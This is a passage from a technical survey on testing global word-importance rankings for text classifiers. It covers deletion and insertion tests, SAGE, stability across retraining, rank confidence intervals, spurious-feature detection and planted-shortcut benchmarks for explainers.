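The difference can be larger in real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling the scores by these limits often changed which classifier appeared to have the better explanations, but mostly preserved the order of the explainers within one classifier. It is therefore reasonable to compare several rankings of one classifier by their deletion scores, but not the raw scores of the 2019 and 2024 studies.

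Document length matters too. Edin and colleagues suspect that classifiers use only a small part of a long text, so most removals have no effect and dilute the average.

Redundant evidence can also hide a word's importance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives two examples from a classifier of short commands. In one, the Portuguese word "horária" accounts for 0.995 of the 0.997 probability. In the other, the classifier is even more confident, but deleting any single word leaves the decision unchanged. A test that removes one word at a time would find no important words in the second command, although the decision must depend on something in the text or on the classifier's default answer.

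### Adding words instead of deleting them

Mor and colleagues ran eight such tests, including the comparison of "disappointed" with "unsatisfied". In each, they took every document with one label and added a short sentence containing one of the top ten words for the opposite label. They then repeated the test with that word replaced or left out. The table shows how much accuracy fell.

| Label favoured by the top word | Top word | Replacement | Fall with top word (points) | Fall with replacement (points) |
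|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine toy review | disappointed | unsatisfied | 32 | 2 |
| Genuine toy review | small | usual | 60 | 8 |
| Spam toy review | classic | board | 52 | 0 |
| Spam toy review | love | animals | 44 | 6 |
| Positive tweet | hand | left out | 44 | 2 |
| Positive tweet | support | back | 62 | 1 |
| Negative tweet | crisis | situation | 62 | 2 |
| Negative tweet | crude | left out | 57 | 7 |

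The top words lowered accuracy by 32 to 62 points, while the replacements lowered it by 0 to 8. Since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the classifiers responded to the particular words.

Changes in meaning probably don't explain the overall result. Some replacements do change the meaning, such as those between "love" and "animals" as the theme of a game, or between a "small" item and a "usual" one. A classifier that understood these sentences perfectly might treat them differently. But the gaps are similar for "disappointed" and "unsatisfied", for "support" and "back", and for leaving out "crude" before "oil prices", where the meaning hardly changes.

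A more serious limitation is that Mor and colleagues wrote the eight sentences by hand and used only words from the probabilistic ranking. The experiment shows that these words matter, but not that the ranking orders them correctly or that another score would have chosen worse ones. A stricter test would add the top words from several rankings to the same documents, along with random words of similar frequency.

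Insertion also has an advantage over deletion, because the result doesn't depend on how often the word already occurs. In the running example, adding the code word to 500 reviews should change many predictions, and adding "lollies" should change none. That would distinguish two words that the average score ranks next to each other. But the added word may have a different effect in its new context, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

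### Deleted text is unlike real text

Like LIME's damaged copies, the texts in a deletion test are bad English, so a fall in probability may only mean that the classifier handles broken sentences badly. Testing LIME this way is also somewhat circular, because LIME and the test both delete words. More generally, Edin and colleagues note that such tests may measure how similar the explanation method is to the test instead of how accurate the explanation is.

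The simplest reply is to compare the ranking with random deletion, as van der Linden and colleagues did. Random deletion also breaks sentences, so if deleting the top-ranked words causes a much larger fall, those words probably matter to the classifier. The comparison is imperfect because deleting a verb may damage a sentence more than deleting "the".

Another reply is to remove the top words from the training data as well, train a new classifier on the rest, and measure how much its accuracy falls. The new classifier has learned from text with gaps, so they are no longer unusual. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises this approach and a problem with it: the pattern of gaps can reveal the label. For example, if a ranking picks out words typical of negative reviews, a review with many gaps is probably negative. Later methods therefore fill the gaps with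 plausible content.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that results after retraining no longer concern the classifier in use, and that a small fall in performance may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the data contains redundant clues. For example, if two spurious words always occur together in the training set, the retrained classifier can use one when the other is missing, even if the original relied only on the missing word.

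The retraining test may not separate good rankings from bad ones very well either. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) used it on census and credit data to compare several explainers, including LIME and integrated gradients, after averaging each one's local explanations into a global ranking. The scores differed by at most 0.010, so either the rankings were about equally good or the test was too coarse to tell them apart.

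A gentler option is to remove only part of a word's embedding. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) randomly sets some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero, with more zeros for words that the explanation treats as more important. No word is removed completely unless its importance is at the maximum. The method needs access to the embeddings, and a partly zeroed embedding isn't natural input either.

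Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace the words instead. They hide the 10% of tokens that an explainer ranks highest, and a second language model fills the gaps with fluent text intended to change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, they hide another 10%, up to half of the text. A better explainer should need fewer replacements.

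They also measured how unusual the altered texts were for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from 2024. They counted a text as unusual if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original film-review sentences. Deleting important tokens made at most 2.3% of the texts unusual for a version fine-tuned on the task, but between 20% and 81%, depending on the explainer, for a version trained to follow instructions in general. With the fluent replacements, at most 11% of the texts were unusual for either version.

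This suggests that the objection to deletion is much stronger for a general-purpose language model used as a classifier than for a fine-tuned one. The figure for the fine-tuned model may be low partly because fine-tuning makes a model worse at detecting unusual text. But different ways of removing words also gave similar rankings of the explainers on the fine-tuned model and quite different rankings on the general-purpose one, which supports the same conclusion.

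On the fine-tuned model, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as choosing tokens at random, while simpler gradient methods did better on both film-review datasets. On the general-purpose model, no explainer consistently beat random choice for news articles. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps for integrated gradients, which may have hurt that method. Combining more explanations won't produce a good ranking if the individual weights are no better than random.

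### Checking against known coefficients

With a linear classifier, nobody needs a deletion test to find out which words matter. Suppose a logistic regression takes word counts as input, and its log-odds are

b + Σ_j β_j x_ij

where x_ij is the number of times word j occurs in document i. Deleting the word changes the log-odds by β_j x_ij, so its total effect across the collection is |β_j| Σ_i x_ij. Anyone building an explanation table can train such a classifier on the same documents, explain it with the same software, and compare the resulting ranking with the exact answer.

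The right comparison depends on the score. Column sums of log-odds weights should follow the total effects, and the average score should follow |β_j| times the word's average count in the documents that contain it. The square-root-sum ranking would agree poorly with the coefficients alone even if every weight were exact, because that score also reflects how common a word is.

Differences between the ranking and the classifier can help locate errors. If a word with a coefficient near zero ranks high, its score probably comes from accumulated noise. If many words with moderate total effects have scores of zero, the limit of K words per explanation may have removed them. Merging tokens incorrectly or averaging over the wrong number of documents should also produce visible differences.

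A method needs to pass this check, but passing is little evidence that it works on a neural network. A linear classifier has no interactions between words, so the check can't test how the method handles phrases like "not bad". I would still run the check first, since a method that fails on a linear classifier is unlikely to do better on a harder one.

### Measuring importance directly

It is also possible to measure a word's global importance without making local explanations first. The simplest measure deletes one word throughout the collection and averages the absolute change in output:

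D_j = (1/n) Σ_i | f(d_i) − f(d_i without word j) |

Documents that don't contain the word contribute zero. For 1,000 documents with 100 distinct words each, measuring every word takes 100,000 runs of the classifier, plus 1,000 for the original documents. LIME takes five million runs at its default setting. Checking only the top 20 words takes at most 20,000 further runs, so there is little excuse for publishing a ranking without this check.

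This test can miss reliance on redundant words. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible" and either word is enough for a negative prediction, deleting only one changes nothing. LIME can give both words some weight because it sometimes deletes them together. A large D_j is therefore good evidence that the classifier relies on the word, at least if the broken text left by the deletion isn't responsible, but a small D_j is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

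Instead of deleting words, Shakeel (2020), in *Local vs. Global Interpretations for NLP*, gives a trained classifier one word at a time, at every possible position in the input, and uses the resulting scores in place of deletion scores. Shakeel used them to explain a convolutional network trained on film reviews and compared them with LIME. Testing words alone avoids redundancy between them but removes all context, so this method can't show how "not" changes the effect of the word after it.

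Other direct measures use the correct labels and ask how much a feature improves the predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, compare several of them:

- Feature ablation trains a new classifier without the feature and measures how much the average loss rises. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse.
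- Permutation importance keeps the classifier but shuffles the feature's values among the documents, then measures the rise in loss.
- SAGE, their own method, measures the feature's contribution to many different subsets of the other features and averages the results.

Feature ablation has the same problem with redundancy as deleting one word. If two words always occur together, a new classifier trained without one can use the other, so both appear unimportant.

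Permutation importance, like the column-shuffling remedy for Shapley values, is hard to apply to text because someone has to decide where the moved words go. It also combines the effects of deleting and inserting words.

SAGE starts by defining the value v(S) of a set of features S. This is the loss from always predicting the average output, minus the loss when the classifier knows only the features in S. With d features in total, the importance of feature j is

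SAGE_j = (1/d) Σ_S [ v(S with j) − v(S) ] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. These values are Shapley values, but they divide up an improvement in prediction across the whole dataset instead of the output for one document. A feature that makes the predictions worse can have a negative value.

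Evaluating every subset of features is impossible when there are more than a few, so SAGE samples subsets. Covert and colleagues found that this took 100 to 10,000 times fewer classifier runs than averaging local Shapley values of the loss. But their largest dataset had 784 features, and a text collection can have tens of thousands of words. They also retrained classifiers on random subsets of features and tested how well the sum of the scores in each subset predicted performance. The correlation was at least 0.96 on three datasets with 12 to 20 features, but only 0.49 on the one with 784. The other measures did no better on that dataset.

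SAGE also needs a rule for filling in unknown features. Its original definition uses values that fit the known ones. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that Shapley-based measures can then give importance to a feature the model doesn't use, because it is correlated with one the model does use. The alternative is to draw the unknown values without regard to the known ones. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package, calls this marginal SAGE. Features the classifier ignores then get zero, which suits a measure of reliance, but the classifier has to process unrealistic combinations. For text, this brings back the problem of broken sentences.

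### Effect on output and effect on accuracy

SAGE and permutation importance can disagree with a correct explanation table, because a word can change many predictions without making them more accurate.

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 posts into atheism and Christianity, and the word "Posting" changes its prediction from Christianity to atheism in 100 of them. If 99 of those 100 posts really are about atheism, deleting the word turns 99 correct predictions into errors and corrects one, so accuracy falls by 9.8 percentage points. If only 50 are about atheism, deleting the word creates 50 errors and corrects 50, so accuracy doesn't change. The classifier relies on "Posting" equally in both cases, but judged by the change in accuracy, the word would seem important in the first and irrelevant in the second.

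An explanation table contains no correct labels, so its scores can only describe the classifier's output, not its accuracy. Covert and colleagues make the same distinction when they classify the mean absolute Shapley value as unrelated to performance. They show that Shapley-based measures of output sensitivity and predictive power agree in a special case, when the loss is the squared error and the model always predicts the true average outcome for its inputs. Real classifiers make systematic errors, which are often the reason for examining them.

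The tests described above also differ in what they measure. Both versions of the deletion test by van der Linden and Mor use the predicted probability. Atanasova and colleagues hide from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10% and track the classifier's performance on the task. Mor and colleagues' insertion test also uses accuracy, but it adds each sentence only to documents with the opposite label. Every prediction that changes to the favoured label is therefore a new error, so the fall in accuracy is close to a direct measure of the word's effect on the output.

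The right test of reliance is the effect on the classifier's output, while the effect on accuracy shows whether that reliance helps on a particular collection. Covert and colleagues used SAGE to check the effect on performance in bank marketing data after deliberately shifting the recorded month by one. The month's SAGE value fell well below its value on correctly recorded data, which pointed to the source of the model's worse performance. A ranking of average effects on the output could have stayed much the same, because the model was still using the month.

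## Whether the ranking survives a repeat run

A ranking can do well on a deletion test and still change when someone repeats the whole procedure. The explainer may make different random choices, the sample may contain different documents, and a retrained classifier may rely on different features. Explaining more documents reduces the variation from the explainer and the sample, but not the variation from training, because all the explanations come from the same classifier.

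### Random sampling in the explainer

LIME deletes words at random, so two explanations of the same document usually differ. *S-LIME* (2021) explained one prediction of a random forest 100 times, using 1,000 synthetic examples each time, and the five features selected varied from run to run. More examples reduce this variation, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested how stable LIME's explanations are for BERT and two related models by comparing the default of 5,000 copies with other numbers between 1,000 and 7,000. On average, the explanations were 82% and 84% similar to the default ones on two text collections, but only 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. Longer documents gave less stable explanations because they need more copies for a good fit.

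If the errors in different documents are independent, averaging reduces them. The standard error of an average of T independent estimates is σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of one estimate, so quadrupling the number of estimates halves the error. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the same rule for sampled Shapley values. In the running example, the noise in each LIME weight has a standard deviation of 0.0125. Over the 60 reviews containing "awful", the standard error of the mean signed weight is about 0.0016, compared with a mean absolute weight of 0.30.

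Averaging does not remove the noise that builds up in sums of absolute weights. Noise alone could give "the" a column sum of about 9. That sum would vary by only about 0.2 from run to run, so the score would be highly repeatable even though it was wrong.

Averaging does not remove a bias that affects every explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tabular data. SHAP fills in the features it treats as absent with values from a set of background cases, often 100. On a large credit dataset, using cluster centres as the background made the explanations much more repeatable than drawing cases at random. But with cluster centres, the top three features for a decision tree differed substantially from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random cases. Cluster centres change what SHAP measures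 in the same way every time.

### The documents explained

Suppose the 1,000 reviews in the running example are a random sample from a much larger collection. Suppose also that each word always has the same absolute weight and that no review contains both "funny" and "awful". The number of reviews with "awful" would typically vary by seven or eight from one sample to the next. "Awful" would overtake "funny" in about a quarter of new samples, even though the classifier had not changed.

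Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for roughly how many cases it takes to separate two features at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 / gap)² × (s_j² + s_k²)

The gap is the difference between the two words' mean absolute weights over all documents, and s_j² and s_k² are the variances of their columns. It takes about 8,300 reviews to separate "funny" from "awful" and about 240 to separate "awful" from "the".

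With real data too, the ranking can depend on which cases are explained. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, drew 1,000 samples of 50 cases each to explain a fixed model of bicycle rentals. One ranking appeared in 69% of the samples, and another, with month and working day in a different order, appeared in 29%. The ranks of words found in only a few documents are even less stable, since a new sample may miss those words altogether.

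### Chance in training

Training a neural network usually involves random starting values, a random order of documents and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce equally accurate classifiers that rely on different words. Their rankings can differ without any measurement error, since each may be correct for its own classifier.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the starting values of their final layers. They used BERT and three related models on four text collections. The two classifiers in a pair made mostly the same predictions. To compare their explanations, the researchers took the top quarter of the tokens in each and divided the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in either list.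 The average overlap was 56% for integrated gradients and 65% for KernelSHAP. Some of KernelSHAP's disagreement may come from the explainer, because it samples at random, but integrated gradients does not. For integrated gradients, the overlap between a trained classifier and one with untrained final layers was 50%, almost as high as the 56% between two trained ones.

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained 200 classifiers to tell French news articles from opinion pieces. All started from CamemBERT, a French model similar to BERT, and differed only in the random seed. The researchers explained two short texts with a method that involves no random sampling, and compared groups of classifiers with similar accuracy. The correlation between explanations was 0.12 to 0.18 for one text and 0.34 to 0.47 for the other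 (1 would mean identical explanations). For a third text, some classifiers emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while another emphasised political actors. A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%, compared with 93.1% to 96.6% for the neural classifiers.

How closely explanations agree across repeat runs depends heavily on the task. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) describes an experiment in which the classes differed only in whether a sentence contained "John" or "James". The explanations from 100 classifiers agreed almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", the correlation fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John". The absence of "John" now decided the label, and the explainer could only give weights to words that were present.

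The data also affects whether training or the explainer causes more variation. Hwang and colleagues found that training generally mattered more on datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, and the explainer on datasets with about 45,000. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied each source of chance in training separately. On tabular data, different starting values generally reduced agreement about the top features more than a different data order or dropout did. The differences were smaller on images.

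All of these studies compared explanations of single predictions. A global ranking could be more stable if chance in training affected each document differently, because those differences would tend to cancel when the explanations were combined. They would not cancel if chance led a classifier to rely more on a particular word, because that word's weight would be larger in many of the explanations.

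### The stable-attribution method

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, tested how well combined scores survive retraining. They used 38,760 English web texts from eight registers, or broad types of writing, such as how-to pages, song lyrics and news. The classifier was XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. Their method works as follows:

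1. Shuffle the documents and put 67% in a training set and the rest in a validation set, keeping the proportions of the classes.
2. Give XLM-R a new, random decision layer and train the whole network.
3. Classify the validation documents and explain the predictions with integrated gradients. Scale each document's weights to unit length, and give a word that the tokenizer has split the highest weight of its pieces.
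4. Keep the 20 highest-weighted words in each correctly classified document, and average each word's weights for each class.
5. Repeat these steps 100 times. Keep the words selected in more than 70% of the runs, drop those in fewer than five documents, and rank the rest by average weight.

Without the 70% rule, the results were poor. For informational description, which includes research papers and reports, the top three words were "lollies", "verdant" and "especially". Nine of the top ten words were selected in only one of the 100 runs, and the other, "colin", was selected in three. The highest-ranked word that met the rule was "abstract", which ranked 45th but was selected in 98% of the runs.

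The average score is part of the cause because it favours words with few weights. But rarity alone doesn't explain why a word was selected in only one run. Even a word that appears in only one document would be in the validation set in about 33 of the 100 runs. In most of those runs, the classifier must have misclassified the document or the word must have missed the top 20.

To collect 100 stable words for a class, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average, and to rank 67,859 for one class. No word was stable for spoken texts. The classifier was worst at recognising this class, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 26%, and its performance varied greatly between runs. The method uses only correct predictions, so it had few to use in a bad run.

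The neural network's top 100 stable words were selected in 74% of runs on average, compared with 92% for a linear support vector machine. This suggests the neural network's explanations are less repeatable, but the selection rules differed. For the linear classifier, the researchers took the 1,000 strongest words per class in each run and set the threshold at 60%.

The results also depend on the settings. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021), an earlier version of the work, lists "lollies" among the top 15 words for the narrative class, and the word was selected in 66% of runs. For the 2022 version, Rönnqvist and colleagues tuned the threshold so that the word lists distinguished the classes and covered their documents. They didn't test, by deleting or inserting words, whether the stable words affected the classifiers more than the words they had filtered out.

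### What a stable word describes

A word that passes the filter reflects the training setup (the data, network and settings). Rönnqvist and colleagues say this is their aim, and it suits a linguist who wants to know what distinguishes web registers. It is less suited to an auditor, who usually has to judge one deployed classifier.

Suppose the code word from the running example affects the classifier in only 10 of 100 training runs. The filter removes it, which is reasonable if the goal is to describe the training procedure. But if the deployed classifier came from one of those 10 runs, the filter has removed the word the auditor most needed to see. The filter may also keep a word that was selected in 75 runs but has no influence on the deployed classifier.

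*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats it as a deep problem that even a faithful explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. This dependence is desirable for an auditor, because that model is the one making the decisions.

A stable word can still be a misleading clue, because a spurious feature that is common in the data will return in every run. The 2021 version describes unstable words as likely to reflect spurious features, but the stable words for opinion texts include "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday", presumably from the dates on blog posts.

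The method also changes the training set, the classifier and the explained documents at once, so a low selection frequency could be due to any of them. Explaining each retrained classifier's predictions on the same held-out documents would isolate the effect of training.

### An interval for each word's rank

Checking the ranking for one fixed classifier doesn't require retraining. After computing the weights for a random sample of documents, the analyst measures the explainer's noise by explaining the same documents again with a new random seed. If that takes too long, 100 documents are enough for a rough estimate. The standard deviation of the differences between the two sets of weights, divided by √2, estimates the noise in one weight. The score of a word like "the" is credible only if the word's mean absolute weight is higher than noise of that size alone would produce.

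The next step is to resample the documents, which requires no further runs of the classifier. A program draws 1,000 rows from the table with replacement, recomputes the scores, and repeats the process many times. The variation in the resampled scores also includes the explainer's noise, as long as that noise is independent between rows. If SHAP used one background sample for every document, the resulting error is the same in every row, and only a rerun with a new background sample can reveal it.

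Neuhof and Benjamini showed that an interval covering the middle 95% of a word's ranks across resamples often misses the word's true rank. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against such intervals because they tend to be too short when scores are close. If ten words have the same true score, one of them will come first by luck, and resampling the same documents mostly preserves its lead.

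Comparing words in pairs works better. For each pair, Neuhof and Benjamini subtract one word's absolute weights from the other's, row by row, and test whether the mean difference is above or below zero. They then correct for the number of tests, for example with Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. A word's best possible rank is one more than the number of words that score significantly higher, and its worst is the total number of words minus the number that score significantly lower.

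Applied to the running example, with blanks counted as zero and assuming that no review contains two of the five rarer words, the method gives these intervals:

| Word | Observed rank | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 1 | 1–2 |
| awful | 2 | 1–2 |
| the | 3 | 3 |
| Spielberg | 4 | 4–6 |
| (code word) | 5 | 4–6 |
| lollies | 6 | 4–6 |

The word "the" has the narrowest interval, although the classifier may ignore it. The interval measures how repeatable the rank is, and accumulated noise produces a very repeatable rank. The intervals for the code word and "lollies" are less reliable than they look, because the tests assume roughly normal averages and each of these words has only one or two nonzero weights. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that their intervals can fail when the weights have extremely long tails.

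A real vocabulary also creates too many comparisons. Comparing every pair of 20,000 words takes almost 400 million one-sided tests, and few differences would remain significant after correction for multiple testing. A practical solution is to choose 50 words using half of the documents and compute their intervals, relative to one another, on the other half. Choosing and testing on the same documents would favour words that ranked high by chance in that sample.

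These tests suit rankings based on averages over all documents, including the ranking by square-root-sum score. The average score divides by a count that changes with the sample, so for that score it is better to resample the documents and compute intervals for the differences between words' scores. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) shows, for a different kind of ranking, that intervals built jointly from such differences remain valid in large samples even with ties.

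## Using the ranking to look for spurious features

A high score shows at best that the classifier uses a word, even if the ranking is repeatable and passes the deletion and insertion tests. Only a person who knows the classifier's purpose can judge whether it should use that word.

A correlation in the training data is weaker evidence, because it doesn't even show that the classifier uses the feature. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. According to *UNMASK*, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "never" as when it doesn't. This odds ratio describes how people wrote the sentences, and it would be the same if a classifier trained on them ignored negation. The odds ratio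 is even higher, at 10.01, for pairs with a word like "always" in the premise and a word like "never" in the hypothesis, but tests showed no clear reliance on this pattern in BERT or in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on more text.

### From a ranked word to a tested suspect

The usual procedure is to rank the words, ask people to flag those that shouldn't affect the classification, and then test each flagged word on the classifier.

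People need to see a word in context before they flag it as spurious. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) is a user study of words that predict a label but look odd to a human reader. "Problems" in positive reviews may be innocent, since satisfied customers write things like "no problems so far". The study mainly warns of the opposite mistake, in which participants who saw only numerical evidence could come to accept a word as strongly predictive without understanding why. A few example sentences may be enough to prevent both errors. Wang and colleagues had people judge words from five sample sentences, then had 25 words judged from every sentence containing them. The two sets of judgements agreed 84% of the time.

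To test a flagged word, an auditor can add it to documents that lack it and count how many predictions change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a measure of this kind for images, which carries over directly to text:

score = P( prediction becomes c after adding the feature | prediction was not c before )

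Here c is the label that the feature favours. They counted a model as relying on a feature if the feature's score was above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score was below 0.1 for every label. A real spurious word could easily score between 0.1 and 0.85.

The *UNMASK* check mentioned earlier takes less work because it needs no new text. It looks at documents where the label favoured by a feature is wrong, and compares how often the classifier predicts that label when the feature is present and when it is absent. For example, if the classifier calls 15% of negative reviews with "Spielberg" positive, but only 5% of other negative reviews, it may be relying on the name. The difference doesn't prove this, because negative reviews of Spielberg's films may also contain more praise than other negative reviews. The check also needs enough documents that contain the feature but don't have the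 label it favours.

### Comparing datasets and swapping synonyms

Wang and colleagues tried to automate part of the flagging. They started with the attention-based ranking described earlier, which includes a frequency penalty, and added two tests to separate spurious words from genuine ones.

The first compares a word's importance in two datasets for the same task. The idea is that "good" should matter in reviews of films and restaurants alike, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films. They run one classifier on both datasets and rescale each set of scores to run from 0 to 1:

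scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

They then subtract each word's scaled score in dataset B from its scaled score in dataset A. The words with the largest differences are the suspected spurious features for dataset A.

Since the classifier is the same in both cases, much of the difference must come from the documents. A word that is common in film reviews but rare in restaurant reviews will show a large difference whether or not it is spurious. The test therefore partly detects specialist vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it also picks out words such as "delicious", which are good evidence in their own domain.

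The second test is meant to remove those words from the list of suspects. It finds synonyms for each suspect word in several dictionaries and databases, replaces the word in every sentence that contains it, and measures how far accuracy falls. If accuracy falls only slightly, the test removes the word from the list. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in one kitchen review changed the prediction from negative to positive, and replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" in another changed it from positive to negative.

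The synonym test catches classifiers that react to a particular word instead of its meaning, but such a word isn't always spurious. In the toy reviews that Mor and colleagues studied, the test would probably flag "disappointed", which had far more effect than "unsatisfied" but is obviously relevant to whether somebody liked a toy. The test can also miss spurious words, because if a classifier has learned to associate every brand of kitchen equipment with negative reviews, swapping one brand for another won't change its prediction.

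Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of the top 50 words at each stage determined the sentiment of the sentences shown. If it didn't, the word counted as a correctly identified spurious word. The table gives the share of such words.

| Ranking | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | Amazon kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance alone | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| After comparing datasets | 4% | 30% | 100% |
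| After swapping synonyms | 32% | 56% | 100% |

The top of an ordinary ranking can evidently contain almost no spurious words or consist mostly of them. Only one word in 50 was spurious for the film reviews, while the most important words for the kitchen reviews already included "utensils", "thermometer" and "Cuisinart". Using integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar final figures, 34% for film reviews and 60% for Yelp.

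These percentages measure whether people thought a word improper, not whether the classifier relied on it or how many spurious words the method missed. Another experiment gives some idea of the misses. The classifier had to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, in data with artificially few female surgeons and male physicians. An existing list of 12 gendered words, such as "she" and "mr.", served as the answer key. Six of the method's top ten words were on the list, and the top 50 contained nine of the 12. This is encouraging, but gendered pronouns are among the most common words in a biography, so it was a favourable case.

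Wang and colleagues also masked the words that people had confirmed as spurious and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy on film reviews then rose from 71.5% to 72.8% for the classifier trained on kitchen reviews, and from 73.1% to 74.1% for the one trained on electronics reviews. In the other four transfers, accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points, and it fell in one of them.

For the occupation classifier, masking the words in training cut the difference in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mainly by lowering accuracy for women from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men fell from 94.0% to 93.3%. Some loss was to be expected, because gender does predict occupation in data skewed this way. Masking the words at test time as well brought overall accuracy back to 97.3%, close to the original 97.5%, but left a difference of 4.6 points.

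*UNMASK* raises the more basic objection that comparing datasets works only if at least one of them lacks the spurious pattern. Datasets often share a bias because people produced them in the same way. If the writers of two datasets both tended to create contradictions by adding "not", the word will rank high in both, and the subtraction will remove it from the list of suspect words. The auditor would then mistake the shared bias for a sign that the word is genuine.

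*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) presents a method that needs no second dataset. The method compares a word's nearest neighbours among the embeddings before and after the language model is trained on the task. To test it, Chew, Lin and colleagues filtered Amazon reviews so that "book" occurred only in positive ones and "movie" only in negative ones, and trained RoBERTa on the result. Before training, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". The classifier had learned the false rule, since its accuracy on unfiltered reviews containing either word was 53.3%, compared with 95.6% for a classifier trained on unfiltered data.

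Chew and colleagues score a word by passing its 100 nearest neighbours from before and after training through a reference classifier and averaging the absolute changes in probability. "Movie" scored 67.4 after the biased training and 0.09 after the unbiased training, while "film" scored 0.03 both times. On ordinary film-review sentences, people judged 53% of the top 50 words spurious, compared with the 32% that Wang and colleagues reported. Chew and colleagues call the two methods' precision similar, which seems fair given how subjective the judgements are. Their score measures how far a word's meaning has shifted inside the model, so measuring the word's effect on predictions still requires a test on real documents.

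### Planted shortcuts

Researchers often use the word "shortcut" for a spurious feature that a classifier has learned. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a classifier learns from natural data, so for *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted their own. They used short film-review sentences, longer IMDB film reviews and Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or harmless. They added 20% more examples to each dataset, containing made-up words that determined the label. In the simplest version, one word was enough. In another, the word counted only if a second made-up word was also present, and in a third, two words had to appear in a particular order.

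They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, BERT and an LSTM scored at least 99.7%, while the same networks trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted words must therefore have been the most important ones, and a good explainer should rank them first. The table shows the share of planted words that each explainer ranked at the top of its local explanations, counting only the top word for the one-word rule and the top two words for the other rules. Each range covers the three datasets.

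| Explainer | Classifier | One word | Two words together | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Length of the gradient | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Integrated gradients from a zero input | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
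| Integrated gradients from a zero input | LSTM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |

LIME is the safest choice for finding a single-word shortcut, because it worked on both networks. The simple gradient method was excellent on BERT but unreliable on the LSTM. Integrated gradients had the opposite pattern, but starting from BERT's mask marker instead of zeros raised its one-word results on BERT to between 0.69 and 0.99. For LIME, replacing words with an unknown-word marker worked better on average than deleting them.

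A figure near 0.5 for a two-word rule usually means the explainer found one word and missed the other. For the LSTM on toxic comments, a reader of the gradient explanations would have had to go 26 words down the list, on average, to find both words of the rule that required them together.

Bastings and colleagues scored the explanations one document at a time. A combined ranking may reveal the planted word even when many of those explanations don't rank it first. An explainer that puts the planted word first in only 29% of documents explains individual documents poorly, but few ordinary words would come first that often, so the planted word could still reach the top of the combined list. However, these shortcuts were as strong as possible, because the planted words were invented and determined the label every time. Real shortcuts are weaker and compete with genuine evidence in the same document.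 The results also come from a single training run of each classifier.

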